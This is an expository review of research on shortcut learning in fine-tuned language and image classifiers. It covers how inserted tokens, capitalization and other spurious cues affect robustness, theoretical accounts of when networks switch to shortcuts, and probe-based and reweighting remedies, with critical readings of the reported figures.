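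The ordering fits the theory but rests on few cases. The ratios 0.57 and 0.65 each have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the order of those two tasks is uncertain. Cruz and colleagues also designed the space-counting feature to be practically impossible to extract. In that task, at 50% counterexamples, GPT-2 did well on cue-only prompts, but its reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features. It had apparently learned to write negative text every time, ignoring the cue without learning the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which GPT-2 failed on prompts with neither feature.

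*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compares how linear a factual relation is inside a model before fine-tuning with how well the relation generalizes afterwards. Across 17 relations, the correlation was 0.85 for OLMo 3 7B and 0.94 for MiniCPM5 2B. This also supports the idea that a model's state before fine-tuning partly determines which patterns it will generalize, although the experiments did not test shortcuts.

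### Predictivity and availability

Researchers can't easily make a cue in real text more extractable without changing it in other ways. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al.) avoids this problem by using artificial data. Each example mixes two numbers, a core feature and a cue, into a longer input. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability, called its predictivity. Multiplying the cue by a constant makes it more available, meaning easier for a network to use, but adds no information about the label.

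When both features were right 90% of the time, small networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, a cue could outweigh the core feature despite being less predictive.

Some reliance on an informative cue is justified, so the researchers score a network's reliance from −1 (core feature only) to +1 (cue only) and subtract the score of the best possible classifier for the same data. The difference is the network's bias. A robustness gap does not separate this bias from justified reliance, so it can be large even for a classifier that uses the training data as well as possible.

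The network matters as well as the cue. On the same data, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones, and nonlinear networks were more biased than linear ones, which showed little bias. In an image test, ResNet-18, a standard vision network, classified pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. It could rely more on the larger shape's colour even when that colour was less predictive than the other shape's.

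By analogy, capitals should be more available than a speaker prefix, because they change nearly every word. But size can't fully explain availability in text, because single planted strings also have strong effects on fine-tuned classifiers.

### One inserted token

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied such small cues in classifiers trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to them. The rank limits how many independent directions training can change the weights in. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA trains 2,000 numbers at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64, compared with a million in full fine-tuning.

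One experiment inserted a date into every training text of one class and trained the model at rank 64. It then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class.

| Training | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted date | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date in every class 0 text | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date in every class 1 text | 512 | 24,488 |

The test set is the same size as IMDB's, which has 12,500 reviews in each class. If it is IMDB, the classifier in the second row got at most 2.5% of the class 1 reviews right. The inserted dates varied from text to text, so the classifier had learned to react to dates in general.

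### Results by proportion

Mateos Salles and colleagues added a token to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the texts in one class and to none in the other. If the two classes are equally common, a third of the texts without the token belong to the marked class at 50%, a fifth at 75% and none at 100%. A classifier that checks only for the token can therefore label every training text correctly at 100%, but not at the lower rates.

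For a 22-million-parameter model on IMDB, the gap grew with rank even when only 25 to 50% of the class was marked with tokens, and this was clearest from 50% upwards. With half of the class marked, accuracy on clean reviews stayed mostly flat as the rank increased, while accuracy on the test set with tokens rose sharply. The gap therefore grew mainly because the model improved on marked reviews, not because it got worse on clean ones.

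An experiment with images shows how much the last step can matter. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, to sort photographs into ten classes. He added a distinctive patch to some images in one, five or all ten classes. The table gives the gap in points at rank 64.

| Images with a patch, within each marked class | One class | Five classes | Ten classes |
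|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 50.0 | 87.8 |

When all of one class's training images carry the patch, the gap equals that class's share of the test set, so the network evidently recognized none of that class's images without the patch. When 75% carry it, the unmarked quarter is enough to prevent nearly all of this loss. The collapse happens somewhere between 75% and 100%, but no measurements in between show whether it is gradual. It resembles the late fall in Singh's capitalization sweep, where the exceptions are also unmarked.

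### Rank and the amount of corruption

Mateos Salles and colleagues marked half of the texts in one class by inserting tokens. They compared light corruption (one token per marked text) with heavy corruption (tokens equal to 10% of the text's length). The gaps below are for Arctic-embed-l, a model with 335 million parameters, on IMDB.

| Inserted tokens | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
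| Light, country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Light, HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Light, date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Heavy, country names | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Heavy, HTML tags | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Heavy, dates | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

They conclude that a higher rank increases reliance on the token under light corruption and reduces it under heavy corruption. The reduction under heavy corruption holds for all three kinds of token, but the increase under light corruption does not hold for dates.

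Gaps this small can occur even when a classifier relies strongly on the tokens. The test set with tokens uses the same settings as the training set, so only a quarter of its reviews should contain them, and a gap of 3 points means a difference of 12 points on those reviews. A classifier that already gets 88% of them right without the token can't gain more than that. Results on CommonSenseQA, a set of questions with five answer classes, support this reading. Marking half of one class there can change accuracy by only about 10 points, and the smallest model's gap was 10.04 at ranks 16 and 32. Gaps from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable.

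In his thesis, Mateos Salles proposes an explanation for the effect of rank, without claiming to have proved it. An inserted token changes the network's representation in roughly one direction, so even rank 1 can exploit it, while the real task needs several directions. Under light corruption, the token is enough to reduce the training error, and extra capacity only improves the network's use of it. Under heavy corruption, the token no longer explains all the data, so extra capacity goes to the task. The last step is doubtful, because half of the marked class lacks the token in both conditions, so the token leaves just as many texts unexplained under light corruption as under heavy.

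Under heavy corruption, much of the advantage of higher ranks disappears with longer training. After 500 updates, the smallest model's gap was 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. After 30,000 updates, the gaps were 5.3 and 4.3, so the model at rank 1 had mostly needed more time to learn the task.

LoRA does not seem to be the main cause of the problem either. With full fine-tuning on IMDB, the gap was 14.8 points for OpenELM-3B and 6.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. With LoRA at rank 64 under heavy corruption, it was 1.2 and 1.1. The comparison is rough because the amount of corruption in the full fine-tuning runs is not stated.

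### Larger models

Under heavy corruption at rank 64, the gap on IMDB fell from 7.0 points for the 22-million-parameter model to 0.85 for Llama 3 with 8 billion. This may not mean that the larger model relied less on the token, since a model that makes fewer mistakes on clean reviews has less to gain from it. Size alone does not prevent a large gap, as Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 points, or about 49 points on the reviews that contained dates.

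Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions share the same supervised fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* tracks three unintended behaviors across these versions, including shorter answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. The smallest version learned the behaviors most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree, with no clear trend by size.

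## What theory predicts about the shape of the curve

Cue strength and model type help explain which classifiers fail early, but not why accuracy falls at a particular prevalence. Theoretical work offers three explanations, based on how many examples a network has to memorize, how many bits it takes to describe a rule, and how many updates it takes to learn one. They predict different effects of larger training sets and longer training, so published experiments can partly distinguish between them.

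### Memorizing the exceptions

A network with far more weights than training examples can reach zero training error in many ways. It can learn the task and memorize the examples the task rule gets wrong, or follow the shortcut and memorize its counterexamples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that training favours whichever solution requires less memorization.

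They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 numbers that depend on the label and 100 that depend on a cue, all with random noise added. They varied the majority fraction, or the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and how noisy the label's numbers were relative to the cue's. Every example carries the cue, so the majority fraction measures the cue's reliability.

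In the standard setting, the majority fraction is 0.9 and the cue's numbers are almost free of noise once averaged, so a classifier that follows the cue must memorize 300 counterexamples. The label's numbers are so noisy that even the best classifier based on them alone would get about 16% of examples wrong, or nearly 480. By this count, the shortcut requires less memorization as long as the majority fraction is above about 0.84.

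The simulation results match this reasoning. With a majority fraction of 0.9, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for the largest models. When the cue matched the label half of the time, large models did better than every small one. Making the cue noisy enough also removed the large models' disadvantage. Training gave extra weight to rare groups in all of these models. Without that weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group in the image experiments.

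The theorem covers a simpler linear classifier whose inputs contain one number for the label, one for the cue, and many columns of pure noise, which let the classifier memorize individual examples. It requires the cue to agree with the label in at least 1 − 1/2001 (about 99.95%) of the training examples. With at least 100 counterexamples, a nearly noiseless cue and enough noise columns, the classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, with high probability. At the same rate of agreement, a reweighted classifier without noise columns, which cannot memorize, misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group if the training set is large enough.

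These conditions imply at least 200,000 examples that follow the cue. Even QQP, where Tu and colleagues counted counterexamples in 0.07% of the pairs, would not quite meet them. The proof needs the 99.95%, but the simulations show harm at 90%, so the proof's threshold is not an estimate of where harm begins.

The proof compares sums of squared weights, because training converges to the classifier with the smallest sum among all those that fit the training set with a given margin. Every memorized example adds to this sum. A classifier that uses only the cue must memorize the counterexamples, so its sum grows with their number. A classifier that uses only the label's feature must memorize the examples that are too noisy to fit otherwise. These are a constant share of the training set, so its sum grows with the size of the whole set. Doubling the data while keeping the cue equally reliable roughly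 doubles both sums, so which feature the classifier uses depends on the fraction of counterexamples rather than their number.

Singh's SST-2 classifiers trained without a cue misclassified about 7 to 8% of sentences, which gives a rough prediction. If that is the share that can't be classified from the text alone, the shortcut requires less memorization once counterexamples fall below 7 or 8%, so the switch to the shortcut should come at a reliability of about 92 or 93%. If the exceptions are unmarked, a classifier that uses only the cue gets half of them right by chance and has to memorize the other half, which moves the switch to a prevalence of about 85%. Singh's capitalization gap is noticeable at 90%, but most of its growth comes after 95%, above both estimates.

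An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA, a set of portraits, supports the idea that the fraction of exceptions matters. They trained large networks to recognize blond hair, which correlates with gender. Networks trained on all the portraits misclassified more than 60% of the worst group. When the researchers deleted portraits until every combination of hair colour and gender was equally common, 3.4% of the data remained. Error in the worst group fell to 15.1%, even though the number of exceptions in the smallest group had not changed. The deletion also balanced the two hair colours, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gender cue.

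The account predicts that larger models rely more on the cue. On CelebA, error in the worst group rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for the largest. Language models do not show this pattern. Sanh and colleagues' TinyBERT failed before the larger BERT-base, and in Tu's experiments BERT-large did better on HANS than BERT-base. One possible reason is that most fine-tuned language models can already memorize their exceptions, while larger ones learn more about the task from pretraining.

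*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also finds that reliance on a cue depends on model size, the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights), and two properties of the data. The first is how much the cue still varies once the core feature is known; it varies little when the two are strongly correlated. The second is how much the cue varies along its main direction, which serves as a measure of the cue's simplicity.

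### When the task rule becomes the shorter description

Counting memorized examples leaves out the difficulty of the rule itself. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues include it by measuring everything in bits. For a training set of *N* examples:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × excess bits per label

The excess is the average number of extra bits needed to state each label because the rule's predictions are worse than the best possible ones. A shortcut takes few bits to describe but leaves a larger excess. Only the second term grows with the data, so the shortcut has the lower total in a small training set and the task rule has it in a large one. The totals are equal at:

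*N* = extra bits to describe the task rule ÷ excess bits per label under the shortcut

This form assumes that the task rule predicts every label perfectly. With two balanced labels and a cue in every example, the excess under the shortcut is then the binary entropy of the cue's reliability *r*:

H(*r*) = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

The table applies the formula to a task rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The 1,000 bits is only an illustrative figure. The application to text is also only an illustration, since the paper's tests use images.

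| Reliability, or prevalence if the rest is unmarked | Excess bits per label, counterexamples | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them | Examples needed if the rest is unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | 2,130 | 213 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 3,490 | 175 | 20,000 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12,400 | 124 | 100,000 |

In the last column, the shortcut doesn't predict the label of an unmarked example, so encoding that label takes one full bit, and 1,000 such examples are needed to justify the task rule. Fewer counterexamples are needed because the shortcut predicts the wrong label with high confidence on each one. The total number of bits needed to encode the labels using the shortcut, divided by the number of counterexamples, rises from 4.7 at 90% to 8.1 at 99%.

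The number of counterexamples needed therefore changes little, from 213 to 124, while their share of the data falls tenfold. This is nearly the opposite of the memorization account, in which their share determines the outcome. Larger training sets should also move the accuracy drop in a sweep toward higher shortcut reliability. The ideal learner would switch to the shortcut at a reliability of 89% with 2,000 examples and 98.7% with 10,000.

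The result changes when the text only partly determines the label. Suppose the wording of a review points to the right label 93% of the time, independently of the cue. If the cue is more than 93% reliable, it leaves fewer bits unexplained on its own than the text does on its own, so no amount of data would favour a rule that uses only the text. The alternative to the shortcut is then a rule that combines both. If that rule takes the same 1,000 extra bits to describe, justifying it requires about 3,900 examples when the cue is 90% reliable, 7,000 at 95% and 32,000 at 99%.

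Even then, more data would not necessarily close the gap. If all reviews are equally clear and the cue is more than 93% reliable, the combined rule still follows the cue whenever the cue and text disagree. Its confidence may differ from the shortcut's, but its predictions are the same, so its accuracy would be zero on a test set where the cue always points to the wrong label.

### A test with coloured digits

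Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits. They trained small networks from scratch to classify whether a digit was at least 5, with the digit's colour as the cue. To estimate the number of bits in each rule, they used training sets of increasing size, as in the probe measurements of extractability, but made only one feature informative and counted only the loss above its final level.

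When colour agreed with the label in 75% of images, the networks relied on colour in small training sets and on the digit's shape in larger ones. Across experiments with different amounts of noise and different features, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually and used both features near the crossover, whereas the ideal learner drops colour completely at that point.

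A second experiment shows how more data can increase reliance on a cue. The cue was a strip of pixels with one of many arbitrary patterns. The pattern and the colour together revealed the label, while the digit's shape matched it only 85% of the time. With moderate amounts of data, the networks used the shape, but with more data they learned the patterns. A complicated cue in text, such as a combination of stylistic habits, might likewise do little harm in a small training set and more in a large one. Capital letters and single planted words are probably too simple for this to happen.

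Marty and colleagues suggest that the task rule takes fewer bits to describe after pretraining, because the network already contains part of the structure the rule needs. If pretraining reduced the extra 1,000 bits to 100, every number of examples in the table would fall to a tenth. They did not test the suggestion, but it fits Warstadt and colleagues' finding that models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples.

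### How a strong cue delays learning

Both accounts so far describe a fully trained classifier, but fine-tuning for a few epochs may stop earlier. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, studied this with a toy task whose examples each contain a cue word and a context word. The context word always determines the label, while the cue word agrees with the label only some of the time. Networks tended to stall at the accuracy the cue alone allows before they learned to use the context.

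The table gives the average number of updates over 25 runs before a network classified every example correctly, with 500 possible context words.

| Cue agrees with the label | One layer | Two layers | Two layers, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 576 | 392 | 407 |
| 75% | 4,321 | 772 | 501 |
| 90% | 7,912 | 1,279 | 657 |
| 96% | 11,127 | 1,953 | 857 |

A limit on training can turn this delay into a robustness gap. With 1,000 updates, the average two-layer network without pretraining would have learned the task at 75% but not yet at 90%. A sweep would show a drop between those two levels, although every network would have learned the task perfectly with more time. With 1,500 updates, the drop would move to between 90% and 96%.

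Chiang pretrained the first layer to predict the cue word from the context word, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words. The prediction then carries at least as much information about the label as the cue does, and Chiang argues that a network can learn from it about as easily. This argument applies to cues that the surrounding text helps to predict, such as "not" in a contradiction. It gives less reason to expect pretraining to protect against an inserted "Speaker 1:", which a model could not predict from the sentence before fine-tuning.

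*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives a formula for the delay. Suppose the network has already learned the cue, which agrees with the label in a share λ of examples, and predicts the label the cue indicates with probability λ. Its error is 1 − λ on each agreeing example and λ on each counterexample. Multiplying each error by the share of examples it applies to gives λ(1 − λ) for both groups, or 2λ(1 − λ) in total. Without a useful cue, the total is one half. The cue therefore multiplies the gradient that teaches the network the task by 4λ(1 − λ).

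| Reliability of the cue | Remaining gradient | Slowdown if training time is inversely proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 times |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.04 | 25 times |

In the experiments, the label was the product of several inputs that were each +1 or −1, and the cue was the product of fewer inputs. Learning time barely changed until the cue was about 80% reliable, then rose sharply. Even at 99%, the networks eventually learned the task perfectly. They received new examples throughout training, so they could not have reached low error by memorizing a fixed set.

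Qiu and colleagues suggest that there is a real threshold. They give two reasons: the cue produces a larger gradient than the task at the start of training only if the correlation is strong enough, and a strong cue is harder for networks to unlearn. However, the formula gives a curve with a nearly flat start and a steep end even without a threshold.

It also gives a rough estimate of where shortcut-free accuracy would drop in a sweep with limited training. If training lasts twice as long as the task needs without a cue, the slowdown leaves too little time to learn the task once the cue is about 85% reliable. This threshold rises to 95% with five times as long and 97.4% with ten times. These estimates are based on a constant slowdown, although Qiu and colleagues' calculations show that it eases as the network becomes more confident in the task.

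When exceptions are rare, 4λ(1 − λ) is close to four times their share of the data. Its product with the number of updates is therefore roughly proportional to the number of exceptions the network has trained on, counting repeats. This means the number of exceptions should matter when the number of epochs is fixed, and their fraction should matter when the number of updates is fixed. Some of the disagreement about whether fraction or number matters may come from how researchers set the length of training.

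Recent proofs support parts of this account. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained to tell whether two inputs differ when a simpler cue also predicts the label. The cue inevitably dominates when it correlates with the label as strongly as possible. The analysis also finds phase transitions, but these occur during training and do not imply a sudden change as prevalence rises.

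*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that early in training, a network learns a frequent cue faster than the core feature if the cue is also the stronger feature. The loss on an example then depends mainly on its cue. The condition matters because, as Qiu and colleagues show, networks can learn the cue and the task at once when the cue is nearly as complex as the task.

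Their results may not transfer well to fine-tuned language models. Pretrained image networks were much less sensitive to strong correlations than networks trained from scratch, and training on MNLI and CivilComments also didn't follow the simple pattern. The researchers point out that deleting a cue in such data, such as a negation, changes the sentence's meaning. Inserted prefixes and capitals are closer to the theory because they aren't part of the meaning.

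### Why a switch can look gradual and a slope abrupt

Even if every classifier switched abruptly, a published curve could be smooth. With 10,000 examples, the description-length formula predicts a switch at a reliability of about 92% if the task rule takes 4,000 extra bits to encode, and at 99.7% if it takes 250. If the number of extra bits varied that much between runs, or between the parts of a task, average accuracy would decline gradually as reliability rose from 92% to 99.7%.

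Qiu and colleagues found that random seeds matter more for some tasks than for others. When the label was a product of inputs and the cue was reliable and fairly complex, many runs on the same training set never learned the task well, while others did. On a task that networks can learn in stages, repeated runs were similar. They consider this second kind of task closer to real data. If sentiment classification can also be learned in stages, shortcut-free accuracy may decline gradually in single runs too.

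Partial reliance on the cue smooths the curve further. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, the best weight on the cue falls to zero only if the network becomes infinitely confident in the task. Training always stops before that, so some reliance remains. When the cue was 60% reliable, the networks gradually lost much of what they had learned about it, but at higher reliabilities they kept it.

Differences between texts have a similar effect. As the cue becomes more reliable, the odds needed to override it rise. Ambiguous reviews fall below this threshold before clear ones do, so accuracy declines one group of texts at a time.

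Plotting reliability as a percentage has the opposite effect and makes the end of the curve look steep. The logarithm of those odds, *r* to 1 − *r*, rises with reliability at a rate of 1/[*r*(1 − *r*)]. The threshold therefore rises about nine times as fast per percentage point at 99% as at 90%, and about 25 times as fast as at 50%. If accuracy fell linearly with the log odds, its slope against the percentage would steepen by the same factors.

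Even on a logarithmic scale, Singh's capitalization gap grows faster after 95%. The extra growth could come from a real switch, from too little training, or from a test set in which many reviews have evidence strong enough to override the cue at 95% but not at 99%. Singh's sweep cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Which results fit which account

The accounts differ most clearly when the training set grows. The table shows how reliance on the cue should change under each account. The last column assumes a fixed number of epochs.

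| Five times as much data, with | Memorization | Description length | Delayed learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same share of exceptions | About the same | Less reliance | Less reliance |
| The same number of exceptions | More reliance | The same or slightly less | About the same |

Singh's two training sizes can be compared at the same ratio or with the same number of unmarked texts. At the same ratio, Gemma's capitalization gap was nearly the same in both sets, which fits memorization, while Llama's was smaller in the larger set, which fits the other two accounts. With the same number of unmarked texts, both models showed a larger gap in the larger set, which only memorization predicts. This result is harder still to reconcile with description length if lower-case negatives count as counterexamples. Following the cue would then leave about 290 bits unexplained in the smaller set and 405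 in the larger, so the larger set should have produced the smaller gap.

Experiments disagree about whether the number of counterexamples or their fraction matters. In the 2026 experiments in which pairs of features competed on Qwen3-1.7B, the number mattered and the fraction did not. This fits description length, and it also fits delayed learning if the number of epochs was fixed. The similar starting points in the sweeps by He and Sanh suggest that the fraction matters, although those two experiments differ in many other ways.

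The effects of longer training fit the delayed-learning account best. With extra updates, BERT made late gains on HANS, and the gap shrank in Mateos Salles and colleagues' smallest model at rank 1. The memorization and description-length accounts don't explain these changes because they concern only the final classifier.

None of the ideal switches explains why accuracy in the older sweeps began to fall so early, at a cue reliability of about 73%. BERT misclassifies about 9% of SNLI without the cue, so the memorization count predicts a switch near 91%. Description length predicts an even later switch. By the two-label formula, in a training set of SNLI's size, even a task rule that took 100,000 more bits to describe would be the better choice until the cue was about 97% reliable. The early decline looks more like the result of a weighted mix of cue and text.

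The experiment suggested earlier, which puts the same 100 counterexamples in training sets of three sizes, would also distinguish the memorization account from the description-length account. Given the cue, encoding the labels still takes 469 bits in a set of 1,000 examples, 808 in a set of 10,000 and 1,141 in a set of 100,000. If the task rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue, the description-length account predicts that the classifier would learn the task only from the largest set, even though 99.9% of that set's examples follow the cue. The memorization account predicts that the classifier would rely on the cue most after training on the largest set.

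## Probes inside the model and training remedies

Singh examined how a cue changes a network's internal representation of a text during training, which the theories above do not describe, and concluded that a cue does harm when the network represents it in nearly the same direction as the label. Singh then designed a training penalty based on this idea and compared it with an existing remedy. Other researchers have tried remedies that use a second, deliberately biased model, differences between data sources, or an instruction in the prompt.

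### The angle between cue and label

Each layer of a language model turns a text into hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results to predict some property of the text. Its weights define a direction, and moving a hidden state in that direction raises the probe's score. At every tenth of the training run, Singh averaged the hidden states over each text's tokens and fitted two probes at each layer, one for the label and one for the cue. CDRE (Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement) is the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

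CDRE = |*w*(label) · *w*(cue)| ÷ (‖*w*(label)‖ × ‖*w*(cue)‖ + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. CDRE is 0 if the two directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the label probe has weights (1, 0). If the cue probe has weights (0, 1), CDRE is 0, and moving a text's hidden state two units in the cue direction leaves the label probe's score unchanged. If the cue probe has weights (0.6, 0.8) instead, CDRE is 0.6, and a two-unit move in that direction raises the label probe's score by 1.2.

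*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes directions that are not perpendicular as entangled, and notes that some entanglement may be inherent in the features. Toxic text, for example, usually has negative sentiment. Word overlap and entailment in MNLI could also be inherently entangled, because overlap is weak but real evidence of entailment.

Singh reports that at 99% prevalence, CDRE is high for capitalization in the deeper layers and much lower for the speaker prefix, although the cue probe detects the prefix with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Singh infers that a cue is harmful when its direction aligns with the label's direction, not merely when the network represents it.

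However, CDRE leaves out the classifier's output layer, which makes the prediction. If the output layer in the example computes *x* + 3*y*, moving a text two units along (0, 1) changes the classifier's score by 6, even though CDRE is 0. Similarly, the near-perfect shortcut-aligned accuracy of Singh's classifiers shows that they rely heavily on the speaker prefix, so the output layer must be using it despite the low CDRE.

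A more direct measure compares the cue's direction with the direction that changes the model's answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for language models that judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. It also compares the resulting cosines with those of 1,000 random directions, a baseline that Singh does not provide.

### CDRE and the size of the gap

The table shows CDRE alongside the robustness gap at 99% prevalence. Singh plots CDRE over training but gives few exact values, so the third column shows the approximate range of each plot's axis. The last two columns come from the comparison of remedies and show results before any remedy was applied.

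| Cue | Model | CDRE in the plots | Gap in the sweep | Final CDRE, remedy comparison | Gap, remedy comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 0.26 to 0.28 | 51 | 0.284 | 30.2 |
| Capitalization | Gemma | 0.31 to 0.34 | 39 | 0.225 | 37.4 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 0.09 to 0.15 | 30 | 0.007 | 14.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 0.08 to 0.14 | 15 | 0.009 | 11.5 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 0.10 to 0.15 | 15 | not stated | 15.0 |
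| Word overlap | Gemma | 0.06 to 0.11 | 11 | not stated | 13.0 |

Capitalization has both the highest CDRE and the largest gaps, as Singh claims. Within capitalization, though, the model with the higher CDRE has the smaller gap. This is Gemma when CDRE is taken from the plots and the gap from the sweep, and Llama in the remedy comparison. Llama's CDRE is about the same for the speaker prefix as for word overlap, but its gap in the sweep is twice as large for the prefix.

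Singh's text reports a final CDRE below 0.01 for the speaker prefix, but the plots show about 0.1. The values may come from different runs or layers, but Singh does not explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because 0.1 is no lower than the plotted values for word overlap, which Singh treats as real entanglement.

The SST-2 probes are also noisy, because Singh fitted them on a pool of only 100 texts, some of which were held out for testing. If the probes use the standard penalty on large weights, each probe's weight vector is a weighted sum of the hidden states it was fitted on, so both vectors lie in a space of at most 100 dimensions. Two random directions in such a space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.08, so a CDRE of 0.1 for the prefix could be due to chance. The capitalization values are well above this. The MNLI pool has 500 pairs, so its chance level is about 0.04.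 Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so the true chance levels are probably higher.

The pool's composition could also raise CDRE. Singh describes the pool as balanced, with a "50/50 shortcut mix". If this means that half of the texts have a cue that agrees with their label and the other half have no cue, then cue and label are correlated within the pool. The two probes would then tend to point the same way whether or not the network relies on the cue.

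Averaging over tokens may also favour capitalization, which changes nearly every token, over a prefix that adds only a few. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which describes the Qwen3-1.7B contests, reports separate probes on the averaged activations and on the final token, where the model is about to answer. A similar pair of probes could show whether averaging hides the prefix's influence.

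All of Singh's CDRE plots are for 99% prevalence, so even if CDRE is reliable, they don't yet explain the shape of the curve. Measuring CDRE at 90 and 95% would show whether it jumps at the same prevalence as the gap. Singh also writes that CDRE sometimes rises before accuracy falls, but the plots don't show accuracy during training. For capitalization in Llama, CDRE hardly changes between the first and last measurements, so the cue and label may have been aligned before fine-tuning.

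Low cosines have misled researchers in other settings too. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that a direction related to honesty was largely separate from a confounding one left by fine-tuning, but removing the confounding direction still increased the honesty probe's error by 4 to 23%. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone can't rule out a confound. Testing reliance on a cue requires changing the cue in the text and measuring the effect on predictions, as Ravuru and Srivastava did for word overlap.

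### Remedies at 99% prevalence

The CDRE penalty adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = error on the labels + 0.1 × correlation penalty

After the first 50 updates, Singh recomputed the two probe directions every 10 updates from a balanced pool of texts. The penalty discourages the final-layer hidden states from varying along both directions together.

Singh compared this penalty with Just Train Twice. The first stage trained a classifier for two epochs, and the second trained for three, giving the first classifier's errors five times the usual weight. The table shows shortcut-free accuracy after training on 10,000 examples, with the robustness gap in brackets.

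| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | CDRE penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 69.6 (30.2) | 79.6 (20.3) | 67.9 (32.0) |
| Capitalization | Gemma | 61.2 (37.4) | 71.2 (27.3) | 62.7 (36.1) |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 (14.0) | 85.8 (14.2) | 88.1 (11.9) |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 (11.5) | 88.0 (11.6) | 88.9 (9.1) |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 (15.0) | 90.2 (4.8) | 81.6 (14.1) |
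| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 (13.0) | 91.3 (2.6) | 81.6 (11.6) |

The penalty raises shortcut-free accuracy for capitalization and word overlap, but not for the speaker prefix. All four reported gains are exactly 10.0 points, and Singh does not comment on this.

For capitalization, the penalty leaves shortcut-aligned accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.9% for Llama and 98.5% for Gemma, so both classifiers still use the capitals when they are available. The penalty also lowers CDRE, from 0.284 to 0.074 for Llama and from 0.225 to 0.054 for Gemma. This drop is weak evidence that the penalty works as intended, because the penalty directly discourages the alignment that CDRE measures. A CDRE near zero also does not guarantee a small gap. With the penalty, Gemma still has a 27-point gap for capitalization, more than twice its gap for the speaker prefix without the penalty.

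### When the first classifier makes too few mistakes

According to Singh's appendix, Just Train Twice often performs worse than ordinary training. In the table, however, it has higher shortcut-free accuracy in five of the six rows, all except capitalization in Llama. The gains range from 0.3 to 2.1 points. With 2,000 test examples, sampling error alone is about one point for each accuracy, so such small gains from single runs are weak evidence that the method helps.

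Singh attributes the weak results to the first classifier making too few mistakes. Llama makes only 7 errors on the capitalization data, so even at five times the usual weight, they count for no more than 35 ordinary examples among 10,000 in the second stage. Nearly all of the unmarked texts get no extra weight.

On MNLI, the first stage produced 92 errors for Llama and 291 for Gemma. More errors don't necessarily help. At 99% prevalence, only 100 of the 10,000 pairs are counterexamples, so at least 191 of Gemma's errors were pairs that agreed with the cue. Giving those pairs extra weight does nothing to discourage the shortcut.

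Stopping the first stage earlier might leave more exceptions misclassified, since classifiers tend to learn them late. But it would also leave more ordinary examples misclassified, and it would not help if the training data contained no exceptions.

### Training against a biased model

He et al. use a deliberately biased classifier that receives only part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise, so the examples it predicts well are probably those that a cue gives away. They freeze this classifier, add its scores to those of the main classifier, and train the main classifier to make the combined prediction correct. At test time they use only the main classifier. The method is called residual fitting because the main classifier learns what the biased one leaves unexplained.

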